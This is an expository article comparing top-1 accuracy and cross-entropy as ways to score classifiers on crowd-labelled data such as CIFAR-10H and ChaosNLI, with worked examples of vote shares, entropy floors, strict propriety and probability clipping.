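# Cross-entropy and top-1 accuracy on crowd-labelled data: why they can rank classifiers differently

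## Crowd votes and predicted probabilities

A classifier is a program that assigns an image or a text to one of a fixed list of classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Researchers test classifiers on items that people have labelled, and people who label the same item often disagree. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) includes one such item, a tiny photograph of an animal whose official label is "deer". Of the 50 people who labelled it, 33 chose dog, 13 chose deer and 4 chose horse.

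Suppose that two classifiers, invented here for illustration, process the same photograph and give next to nothing to any other class:

| | Dog | Deer | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 50 votes | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Classifier A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Classifier B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Both classifiers give dog the highest probability, but A's probability for dog is close to the crowd's vote share, while B's is almost 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items on which a classifier's most probable class matches a stated reference label. A and B tie on this photograph because both are right if the reference is the most popular vote and wrong if it is the official label. Cross-entropy against the votes is the negative sum over classes of the vote share times the natural logarithm of the predicted probability, averaged over items. Lower is better, and A's cross-entropy on this photograph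 is clearly lower than B's.

Two methods can tie on one score and differ clearly on the other. Over a whole dataset, one method can even beat another on accuracy and lose to it on cross-entropy, with the same items and votes. The question is when and why this happens, and which ranking to use when choosing a method.

### From votes to a label distribution

Many crowd labels come from online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a researcher pays workers a small sum to label a batch of items. Each worker sees some of the items, and each item goes to several workers. The researcher gets a list of which worker gave which class to which item.

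*Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for handling such lists, describes the two simplest ways to use them. The first is to divide the number of votes for each class by the number of people who voted on the item. This gives the label distribution, written p, which is 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08 for the photograph above. The second is to keep only the class with the most votes, the plurality label. People usually call this the majority vote, even when the winning class has well under half of the votes.

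The plurality label discards the ambiguity by construction, as Lefort and colleagues note. Nobody can recover the votes from it, which is a good reason to follow their advice that dataset makers publish the individual answers along with the rule for combining them into a label. Both methods also give careful and sloppy workers equal weight, unlike more elaborate models. The best known of these, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates how often each worker mistakes each class for each other class and weights the answers accordingly.

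A label distribution computed from crowd votes is an estimate of the true distribution, which is the one that unlimited votes from the same population would give. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the observed shares from the underlying distribution that they estimate, which matters when votes are few. If the true share for dog is 0.66, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.07 with 50 voters and by about 0.21 with five.

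A second problem with small crowds is that a reasonable class may get no votes. Uma and colleagues worked with one dataset of words from Twitter posts, with five votes per word, and one of outdoor scenes, with about two and a half votes per image. On 11% of the items, nobody had voted for the official label. They exponentiated the vote counts before dividing by the total, so that every class kept some probability. Counts of 3, 2 and 0 then become about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.035 instead of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With 50 voters, the same method would give nearly all the probability to the leading class, and Uma and colleagues used plain vote shares for the dataset that contains the deer photograph.

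Annotators can also provide more information than a single vote. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), annotators gave probabilities for an image's possible classes and could mark others as definitely impossible. Their answers captured much of the information in a large crowd's votes, but required far fewer people. Single votes are still the usual format.

### Entropy as a measure of disagreement

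Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a label distribution p, where p_k is the share of votes for class k, the formula is

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and a class with no votes adds nothing. Take an item with ten voters who all agree. The only share is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and so the entropy is 0. Now let the vote go 6–4. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.673. The highest value that two classes can produce is ln 2, about 0.693, at an even split, so a 6–4 vote is already close to maximal disagreement. Yet both items have a plurality label, it may well be the same one, and nothing in it separates the unanimous item from the contested one.

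The deer photograph, with its three-way split, has an entropy of about 0.83. The maximum for ten classes is ln 10, about 2.30. Papers use different units, which makes their figures easy to misread. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of classes so that entropy always runs from 0 to 1, and other papers use base-2 logarithms.

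### From logits to predicted probabilities

The probabilities on the classifier's side have a different origin. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the predicted probability of class k is

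q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k. The results are all positive and add up to 1, and together they make up the predicted distribution, written q.

Classifier A's row in the table comes from logits of 2 for dog, 1 for deer and 0 for horse. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Classifier B's row comes from logits of 6, 3 and 0, which put the classes in the same order but with gaps three times as wide. The softmax turns gaps between logits into ratios between probabilities, so dog is 2.7 times as probable as deer for A, where the gap is 1, and 20 times as probable for B, where the gap is 3.

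Exponentiation preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit always has the highest probability and is the top-1 class. Two networks can therefore agree on the top-1 class of every item in a dataset and still differ enormously in how much probability they give it. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) shows photographs on which a conventionally trained network has the same first choice as people, and so perfect accuracy. On some of them the network is far more confident than the crowd, on others less so, and sometimes it gives the remaining probability to the wrong classes.

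### CIFAR-10H

Those photographs, including the deer that fifty people could not agree on, come from CIFAR-10H. Peterson and colleagues built it from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32×32-pixel colour images, by collecting new labels on Mechanical Turk for all 10,000 test images. The test set has 1,000 images from each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). After some practice, each of 2,571 workers labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. The instructions asked for speed and accuracy but set no time limit. Every 20 trials, workers saw an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63.

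Peterson and colleagues chose the images partly for their low resolution. They explain that people make so few mistakes on sharp photographs of clearly distinct things that a crowd of modest size would hardly disagree, whereas 32-pixel images leave room for doubt.

Even so, most of the images are easy. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, calculate that on average 95% of the votes on an image go to its plurality label. Singh and Pakrashi count only 35.7% of the images as unanimous, but a single stray vote out of 51 breaks unanimity. The average entropy they report comes to about 0.17 in natural logarithms, far below the deer photograph's 0.83. When votes split, they tend to split between similar animals, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. Highly contested images are a small part of the dataset, so averaging over all 10,000 images dilutes their effect.

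Every image in CIFAR-10H has two possible reference labels: the official CIFAR-10 label and the label with the most new votes. The two usually agree. Schmarje and colleagues show a row of images officially labelled cat, for which the share of people who chose cat ranges from 100% down to 4%. At the low end, the most common choice is dog, frog or deer.

### ChaosNLI

The other dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 464,500 judgments about sentences. In natural language inference, a reader gets a short context and a statement, and decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). SNLI and MNLI are two large collections of such pairs, whose development sets came with five labels per pair. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, selected pairs on which only three of the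 five labels agreed, 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, and collected 100 new judgments on each. They also collected 100 judgments on each of 1,532 items from αNLI, where the reader chooses which of two hypotheses better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

Quality control is difficult when the aim is to record disagreement, because a worker who disagrees with the others has not necessarily done anything wrong. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers on a separate set of easy examples, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. A new worker had to get five of these right to begin, then score at least 75% on a training round of 10 to 12. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden easy example, and anyone who scored below 75% on these or got four in a row wrong was removed. For the SNLI and MNLI pairs, about 40% of applicants failed the first test.

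With 100 votes, the splits become quite fine-grained. In one SNLI example, the context describes a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so the plurality label depends on how the tie is broken. *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more divided example, in which an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom and the statement is that she is sewing. The vote was 35 for entailment, 34 for contradiction and 31 for neutral, so just over a third of the voters chose the "majority" label.

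Five votes were often too few to identify the most popular label. When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes per pair, the plurality label changed on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs that they relabelled. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, presumably because headphones can be silent.

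These figures describe pairs chosen for their difficulty, and they would be much lower for the full original datasets. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues gathered 50 labels on each of 100 SNLI pairs whose five original annotators had all agreed. The average entropy was about 0.21, compared with about 0.55 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI (both converted from bits to nats). The ChaosNLI average is still more than three times that of CIFAR-10H, even though the maximum possible entropy is lower with three classes (ln 3, about 1.10) than with ten. Contested items are the norm in the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI but uncommon in CIFAR-10H.

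### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from poor images. Hechinger and colleagues show a CIFAR-10H picture, officially a deer, that drew votes for almost every class.

Vague categories also cause disagreement. In Hechinger and colleagues' data, trained experts sorted satellite images into climate zones such as compact mid-rise and open low-rise building. They were unanimous on only 77% of the images, partly because neighbouring zones have no sharp boundary between them.

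People also read the same words differently. When told that "a black and white dog" was running through shallow water, 44 readers accepted the statement that two dogs were running through water and 42 rejected it, probably because some pictured a single spotted dog and others pictured two dogs.

And some votes are plain carelessness, a wrong click or a worker in a hurry.

In *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), raters judged whether a given label applied to an image. The images included atypical and artistic depictions, and on 38% of the image-label pairs neither "yes" nor "no" reached two thirds of the answers.

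A 6–4 split can come from a blurred picture or from four inattentive people, and the vote counts alone do not show which. Whether the votes should be the target depends partly on the cause. The worker tests in both datasets remove the worst of the carelessness but not all of it. Even experienced ChaosNLI workers got only about 92% of the hidden easy examples right, so a few dissenting votes out of 100 are weak evidence that a sentence pair is ambiguous. A 50–50 split is stronger evidence because it is much harder to explain by careless mistakes.

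## Top-1 accuracy when annotators disagree

If every annotator chooses the same class and the dataset's maker agrees with them, a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. When annotators disagree, "accuracy" can refer to at least three different measures, and the same predictions can score well on one and badly on another.

### Three versions of accuracy

Write ŷ_i for a classifier's top-1 class on item i, and N for the number of items. Accuracy against the plurality label, or plurality accuracy for short, is

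plurality accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = m_i]

where m_i is the class with the most votes on item i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy against an official label has the same form, but with g_i, the label that an expert or the dataset's maker gave the item:

official-label accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = g_i]

Random-annotator accuracy has no single reference label. It is the chance that the top-1 class matches the vote of one annotator drawn at random, averaged over items:

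random-annotator accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(ŷ_i)

Here p_i(ŷ_i) is the share of item i's annotators who chose the classifier's top-1 class, so an item can earn part of a point.

For the deer photograph from Uma and colleagues, with its 33–13–4 vote, the credit for each possible answer is:

| Top-1 class | Plurality label (dog) | Official label (deer) | Random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.66 |
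| Deer | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dog beats deer by a whole point on plurality accuracy but by only 0.40 on random-annotator accuracy. On official-label accuracy, dog earns nothing.

The official label agrees with 13 voters rather than the 33 who chose dog, but it is based on information that none of them had. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, explain that the makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for class names, shrank the pictures they found and then had people remove those that didn't match. The CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken versions. So the animal probably is a deer, even though most people who see the small picture will take it for a dog. Official-label accuracy tests whether a classifier can identify the object that was photographed,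 while the other two versions test whether it can predict what people see.

Some official labels are based on less information. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) compares a crowd's labels for visibility in camera frames with those of a single reference annotator. Where the reference label was "cloudy", only 21% of the crowd's votes agreed, and 59% were for "obscured". When the reference annotator relabelled 232 frames three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed, though mostly to a neighbouring class. A classifier's accuracy against labels like these depends partly on when the annotator made them.

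The rule for settling disagreements can also affect scores. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a dataset of customer-service texts in which two annotators had marked personal information. When the two disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software almost always kept the first annotator's version. The researchers scored each annotator's work against this official reference and then against a new expert annotation. Against the expert annotation, the first annotator's score was 4.95 points lower and the second's was 2.00 points lower, on a 100-point measure of overlap between marked passages. In Hindi, the first annotator went from 3.97 points ahead to 1.30 behind, although the 1.30-point gap is within sampling error. The study compared people marking passages, so the size of the effect may not carry over to classifiers.

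The order of classifiers can change too. Nie and colleagues compared two language models on the αNLI items in ChaosNLI. RoBERTa-large beat ALBERT by 85.3% to 84.4% on the original labels but lost by 83.7% to 84.7% on the plurality of 100 new votes. Each gap is only about 15 items and could be due to chance. On the SNLI pairs, BERT-large led ALBERT by 1.1 points when the labels came from five votes and trailed it by 4.3 points when they came from 100.

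### The ceiling of random-annotator accuracy

On any one item, a classifier's credit p_i(ŷ_i) cannot exceed the largest vote share, because the top-1 class is one of the classes that people could vote for. Averaging over items gives

random-annotator accuracy ≤ (1/N) Σ_i max_k p_i(k)

A classifier reaches this ceiling by always choosing the plurality label, which also gives it a plurality accuracy of 100%. On CIFAR-10H, the plurality label gets 95% of an image's votes on average, so the ceiling is about 95%. On the sentence pair about the woman at the loom, whose votes split 35–34–31, the best possible answer scores 0.35.

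One minus the ceiling is the lowest possible error rate, which statisticians call the Bayes error. This minimum applies only when the test labels come from the same process as the votes. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, in four different ways, and calculated the minimum error from the CIFAR-10H votes. A Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had an error rate below the minimum in all four cases, which should be impossible when the labels and votes come from the same process.

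Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set. But its error stayed below the floor on a version of the test set without duplicates of training images, and on a newly collected test set. They then replaced each official label with one drawn at random from the image's votes, repeated this 20 times, and found errors about equal to the floor or slightly above it. The floor was a limit on predicting votes on shrunken pictures, but the model had been scored on the official labels. They point out that a classifier with no errors on the official labels would still have an expected error of 0.2 against the votes on an image where 80% of them match its answer.

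The ceiling also assumes that the classifier gives the same answer for an item regardless of the annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tests models that predict each annotator's label separately, and scores each prediction against that annotator's label. If such a model correctly predicted which 13 workers would choose deer, it could match every vote on the photograph.

A classifier's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, although people often treat that rate as the limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. It is possible because two people drawn at random agree with probability Σ p_k², which is never more than the largest share. For the deer photograph, this is 0.66² + 0.26² + 0.08², or about 0.51. A classifier that answers dog matches a random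 person with probability 0.66 and matches the plurality label with certainty.

Real data show the same pattern. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images. Pairs of raters gave the same rating 57.6% of the time on average, while an automatic judge matched the majority rating 67.9% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that language models generally agree more with the majority label of three coders than with the individual coders. Agreeing with a majority label more often than people agree with each other is therefore a low standard.

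### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

With few votes per item, the observed vote shares make the ceiling look too high. Suppose a population is evenly split between two classes and three people vote. The largest observed share is either 1 or 2/3 and averages 0.75, but the true value is 0.5. With 50 voters, the average is still about 0.56. For two classes, Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate is always too high on average, and that the error shrinks much faster for lopsided items than for nearly even ones as votes are added.

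Careless votes can lower a classifier's measured accuracy because they add disagreement unrelated to the item. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes disagreement deconvolution, which compares predictions with each annotator's stable opinion so that momentary slips do not count against the classifier.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much these two problems matter. The study keeps three ways of scoring apart: against a random annotator, against the majority vote, and by cross-entropy against the label distribution. The main data are GoEmotions, 57,828 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each, and the main results use random-annotator scoring. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimates were:

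| Method of estimation | Lowest possible error | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observed vote shares, after removing estimated noise | 0.197 | 80.3% |
| Observed vote shares | 0.258 | 74.2% |
| Mixture model | 0.379 | 62.1% |
| NSB estimator | 0.391 | 60.9% |

The mixture model learns which label distributions are typical of the whole dataset and adjusts each text's few votes towards them. The NSB estimator is an existing correction for small samples. A public RoBERTa classifier trained on GoEmotions had an accuracy of 61.2%. If the plain vote shares are right, it could gain another 13 points, but under the NSB estimate it is already slightly above the highest achievable accuracy. Inoshita treats that result as a warning about the estimate and does not call the classifier superhuman.

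On simulated data with a true floor of 0.261 and three votes per item, the estimate from plain vote shares was 0.072 too low, the NSB estimate was 0.064 too high, and the mixture model's estimate was only 0.001 too high. But the mixture model had an advantage because the simulated label distributions came from the family it assumes. The noise removal is less trustworthy with this few votes. In a test designed to resemble GoEmotions, the estimated noise rate averaged 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212, so noise removal probably discarded some real ambiguity along with the mistakes.

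Estimates of the share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the method. Inoshita got the lowest estimate by using one group of each text's annotators to estimate the irreducible error and the others to score the classifier, so that no vote served both purposes. After trying other settings, Inoshita asserts only that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. This rules out an accuracy near 100% but doesn't show whether the classifier could still improve much. With about three votes per item, a claim that a classifier has reached the human ceiling depends mostly on the estimator.

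### What accuracy leaves out

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which class the classifier gives the highest probability. The size of that probability doesn't matter, so classifiers A and B from the opening example tie on all three versions.

Top-1 accuracy also doesn't depend on how a classifier orders the remaining classes. Classifier A ranked deer second and horse third, as the voters did. If it swapped the two, its accuracy would stay the same, even though more than three times as many people chose deer as chose horse. Peterson and colleagues introduced "second-best accuracy" to recover some of this information by also looking at the classifier's second choice.

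Plurality accuracy and official-label accuracy also don't distinguish errors on clear items from errors on disputed ones. If one classifier calls a unanimously labelled frog a truck and another calls the deer photograph a deer, each loses one item of plurality accuracy. In random-annotator accuracy, the first loses a full point and the second loses 0.66 − 0.26 = 0.40. This loss is the classifier's regret on the item, or how much worse it did than the best possible answer. It equals the largest vote share minus the share for the chosen class.

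The distinction matters because models make more errors on items that annotators dispute. When Nie and colleagues sorted their items by the entropy of the votes, the models' accuracy fell from about 0.9 where people agreed most to about 0.5 where they agreed least. Much of the difference in accuracy between two good models on such a benchmark may therefore come from items whose plurality label has only a narrow lead.

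### Near-ties

Suppose that 51 annotators chose entailment for a sentence pair and 49 chose neutral. A classifier that gives entailment a probability of 0.501 and neutral 0.499 is correct by the plurality label. If 0.002 of probability moves from entailment to neutral, its plurality accuracy on the item falls from 1 to 0, but its random-annotator accuracy falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

When annotators are almost evenly split, the label can flip as easily as the prediction. If the true shares are 51% and 49%, a new panel of 100 people would put neutral ahead about 38% of the time and tie another 8% of the time. Nie and colleagues recruited a second panel of 100 for a sample of 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. Its plurality label matched the first panel's on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. A plurality accuracy of 100% is therefore possible in principle,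 but on MNLI a second human panel with the same task and instructions fell 14 points short of it.

*STABLEVAL* (2026) proves that dropping annotators at random can change how systems rank. If one vote decides an item's majority label, dropping annotators will sometimes flip that label, which can change the order of two systems whose scores are close enough. The proof does not establish how often this happens. The same problem arises when panels differ in size.

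Near-ties can make two versions of accuracy rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A misses the plurality label on three items with 51–49 splits, classifier B misses it on one unanimous item, and they are otherwise equal. A has lower plurality accuracy because it makes three errors to B's one. But A has higher random-annotator accuracy, because its three errors reduce the expected number of matches with a random annotator by only 0.06 in total, while B's single error reduces it by 1.

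### When accuracy is the right score

Many systems have to act on a single class. A photo library puts a picture in one folder, and a moderator removes a post or leaves it up. If all mistakes are equally bad, only the top-1 class affects the outcome, and a probability of 0.67 leads to the same action as one of 0.95. Random-annotator accuracy is then the chance that a person from the crowd would have made the same choice. If outside evidence can establish the correct class, as a biopsy might for a medical image, official-label accuracy is the better measure, however the annotators voted. The case for top-1 accuracy is weaker when some mistakes are much worse than others. A doctor may want to order a test for a disease with a probability of only 0.1, and that decision depends on the probability being right.

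Accuracy also has practical advantages. It always lies between 0 and 1, and on a set of N items no single item can change it by more than 1/N, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate the average. Because it requires only an answer, researchers can use it to compare classifiers with people, or with systems that give no probabilities. Peterson and colleagues, though interested in the full distribution, still call accuracy "a centrally important measure". Readers need no background to understand that a classifier matched the plurality label on 95 items out of 100, but to interpret a cross-entropy of 0.3 they need to know the lowest possible score.

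## Cross-entropy against the votes

Unlike top-1 accuracy, cross-entropy against the votes depends on how much probability the classifier gave to every class that people chose. For N items, the formula is

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_i(k) ln q_i(k)

where p_i(k) is class k's share of the votes on item i, and q_i(k) is the classifier's probability for that class.

### One vote at a time

The formula is easiest to understand by scoring each vote separately. If an annotator chose class v, the log loss of that vote is −ln q(v). It is 0 when the classifier gave v a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as the probability approaches 0. If n people voted on an item and n_k of them chose class k, the average log loss of their votes is

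Σ_k (n_k/n) × (−ln q_k) = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

because n_k/n is the vote share p_k. The right-hand side is the item's cross-entropy.

On the deer photograph, classifiers A and B from the opening example have these losses per vote:

| | Dog (33 votes) | Deer (13 votes) | Horse (4 votes) | Average over 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.408 | 1.408 | 2.408 | 0.828 |
| Classifier B | 0.051 | 3.051 | 6.051 | 1.311 |

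B's loss is only 0.357 lower on each dog vote, but it is 1.643 higher on each deer vote and 3.643 higher on each horse vote.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) states that the expected log loss on one vote drawn at random from p is the cross-entropy between p and q. Random-annotator accuracy uses the same random draw but scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If every item has the same number of votes, cross-entropy over a dataset equals the average log loss of all the votes. The number varies a little in CIFAR-10H, so pooling the votes would give some images slightly more weight than averaging image by image would.

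### The entropy floor

Adding and subtracting Σ p_k ln p_k splits an item's cross-entropy into two parts:

−Σ p_k ln q_k = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the votes, which is the same for every classifier. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly q matches p. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. For the deer photograph, H(p) is 0.827. The KL divergence is 0.001 for A and 0.484 for B, so almost all of A's cross-entropy comes from disagreement among the voters.

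Since KL divergence cannot be negative, no classifier can have a cross-entropy below the average entropy of the label distributions. This entropy floor differs between datasets, so a raw score cannot be interpreted without it. If every item is unanimous, the floor is 0 and a score of 0.30 is entirely due to the classifier's error. On CIFAR-10H, the floor is about 0.17, so the classifier's error accounts for only about 0.13 of the same score. On the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, the floor is about 0.55, so a score of 0.30 is impossible unless it was computed with different units, labels or items.

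A score of 0.60 is possible on all three, but it is much more impressive on some than on others:

| Dataset | Entropy floor | KL divergence at a score of 0.60 | Score with equal probabilities for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, all items unanimous | 0 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.17 | 0.43 | 2.30 |
| SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.10 |

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. On the same items, the lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, which is the same for every classifier. Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by this constant, as Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) note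 for CIFAR-10H in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, so the two scores always rank classifiers in the same order.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also give a "human ceiling" of 0.55 for CIFAR-10H, the cross-entropy between independent groups of people. This is about three times the entropy floor, and some networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on votes got down to about 0.28. One group's vote shares are probably a poor forecast of another's because the groups are small. If nobody in the first group chose horse but somebody in the second did, the first group's forecast for horse is zero, which makes the cross-entropy very large.

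The units of the floor also need checking. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) lists an average entropy of 0.24 for a subset of CIFAR-10H with many contested images, but its plot of the same entropies is normalised for the number of classes. If the 0.24 is also a fraction of the maximum, the floor is about 0.55 nats, and subtracting 0.24 from a cross-entropy in nats would make a classifier look much worse than it is.

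### Strict propriety

Gneiting and Raftery (2007) call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better, but most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Lower is also better for cross-entropy.

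To prove that cross-entropy is strictly proper, it is enough to show that KL(p‖q) is positive unless q = p. The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the classes that have votes,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(q_k/p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k/p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of these classes cannot add up to more than 1. For KL divergence to be zero, both inequalities must be equalities, which requires q_k = p_k for every class with votes. Those probabilities then add up to 1, so q_k = 0 for all other classes and q = p.

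The same argument works for the true distribution when the votes are only a sample from it. Cross-entropy is linear in the vote shares, so averaging it over many crowds of any size gives the cross-entropy against the true distribution.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery give it as an example under the name "zero-one score". A classifier that reports the true probabilities gets the best possible random-annotator accuracy, but so does any other classifier with the same top-1 class. On the deer photograph, a classifier that gave dog 0.11 and each of the other nine classes about 0.099 would have the same accuracy as one that reported the vote shares exactly, but its cross-entropy would be 2.24 instead of 0.83.

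Dropping the logarithm and averaging the probabilities that the classifier gave to the votes produces a score that is not proper. On the deer photograph, reporting the vote shares would score about 0.51, the chance that two random voters agree, while giving dog a probability of 1 would score 0.66. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same fault in the version of this score for continuous quantities, which encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely values.

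### Small probabilities, zeros and clipping

Suppose that 90% of the votes on an item are for one class and 10% for another. The table gives the cost of different probabilities for the minority class, with the rest going to the majority class:

| Probability of the minority class | Cost from the 10% | Cost from the 90% | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.095 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.461 | 0.009 | 0.470 |
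| 0.0001 | 0.921 | 0.000 | 0.921 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

Each time the minority class's probability falls by a factor of ten, the minority votes add another 0.230 to the cross-entropy, while the majority votes can reduce it by at most 0.095 in total. At a probability of 0.0001, the classifier's cross-entropy is higher than the 0.693 it would get by giving both classes a probability of 0.5, even though its top-1 class matches 90% of the votes.

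A predicted probability of zero doesn't affect the cross-entropy if nobody votes for the class. But a single vote for that class has an infinite log loss, which makes the average over the whole dataset infinite. In theory the softmax never produces an exact zero, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to zero if its logit is about 100 or more below the largest one. Saving probabilities to two decimal places can also produce zeros. Classifier B's probability for horse is 0.0024, which appears as 0.00 in the opening table, so calculating B's cross-entropy from that table would give infinity because of four horse votes.

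The usual remedy is clipping, which means replacing every probability below some small number ε with ε. The choice of ε can decide which method wins. Suppose method C gives zero probability to a class with 10% of the votes on 2% of the items, and all other terms in its cross-entropy add up to 0.30. Method D produces no zeros and scores 0.34. With ε = 0.001, the zeros add 0.014 to C's score, and C wins with 0.314. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, they add 0.069, and C loses with 0.369. Researchers who use clipping should therefore report ε and check whether the ranking holds for other reasonable values.

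Clipping also slightly weakens strict propriety, since all probabilities below ε now receive the same penalty. Some researchers have stopped using cross-entropy for this kind of comparison. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting annotators' disagreements that previously used cross-entropy but replaced it with other measures of distance after a study found that it had several counterintuitive properties.

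### Hard-label cross-entropy

Researchers also use the name cross-entropy for hard-label cross-entropy, which puts all the weight on one reference label instead of using the vote split. If that label is the plurality label m, the score for an item is −ln q(m). The minimum is 0, which a classifier reaches by giving m a probability of 1, however divided the votes are.

For an item with a 6–4 vote, the two scores favour opposite behaviour:

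| Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy against the votes | Hard-label cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.778 | 0.223 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

Hard-label cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how the classifier divides probability among the labels other than the reference label, as Peterson and colleagues point out. If classifier A swapped its probabilities for deer and horse, its hard-label cross-entropy with dog as the reference would stay at 0.408, but its cross-entropy against the votes would rise from 0.828 to 1.008.

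Both scores are strictly proper, but cross-entropy against the votes evaluates predictions of a single annotator's label, while hard-label cross-entropy evaluates predictions of the plurality label. If 60% of a large population would choose entailment, the best prediction for a single annotator is 0.60. But entailment will win outright in about 97% of panels of 100 people, so a prediction of 0.97, which would be overconfident for a single annotator, is roughly right for the plurality label.

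The problem comes from using the plurality vote as the label. Having only one label per item does not cause it if that label is the vote of an annotator drawn at random. The classifier's expected log loss on such a label equals the cross-entropy against the votes, by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's identity. On a large enough dataset, one random vote per item would give about the same average score as a hundred.

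### The case for scoring against the votes

Strict propriety says which prediction is best for a given p, but it does not say that p should be the target. The argument for using the votes has three premises:

1. An item's vote shares estimate the probability of each label.
2. A good classifier should report those probabilities.
3. Cross-entropy against the votes is best when it does.

Peterson and colleagues argue that a classifier should have a low expected loss on labels it has not seen, and calculating this loss requires the probability of every possible label for the image. Keeping only the most popular label would be right if all the others had zero probability, but people's confusions suggest that they don't. Nobody can repeatedly draw fresh true labels for a photograph, so Peterson and colleagues use human votes as the best available estimate of these probabilities.

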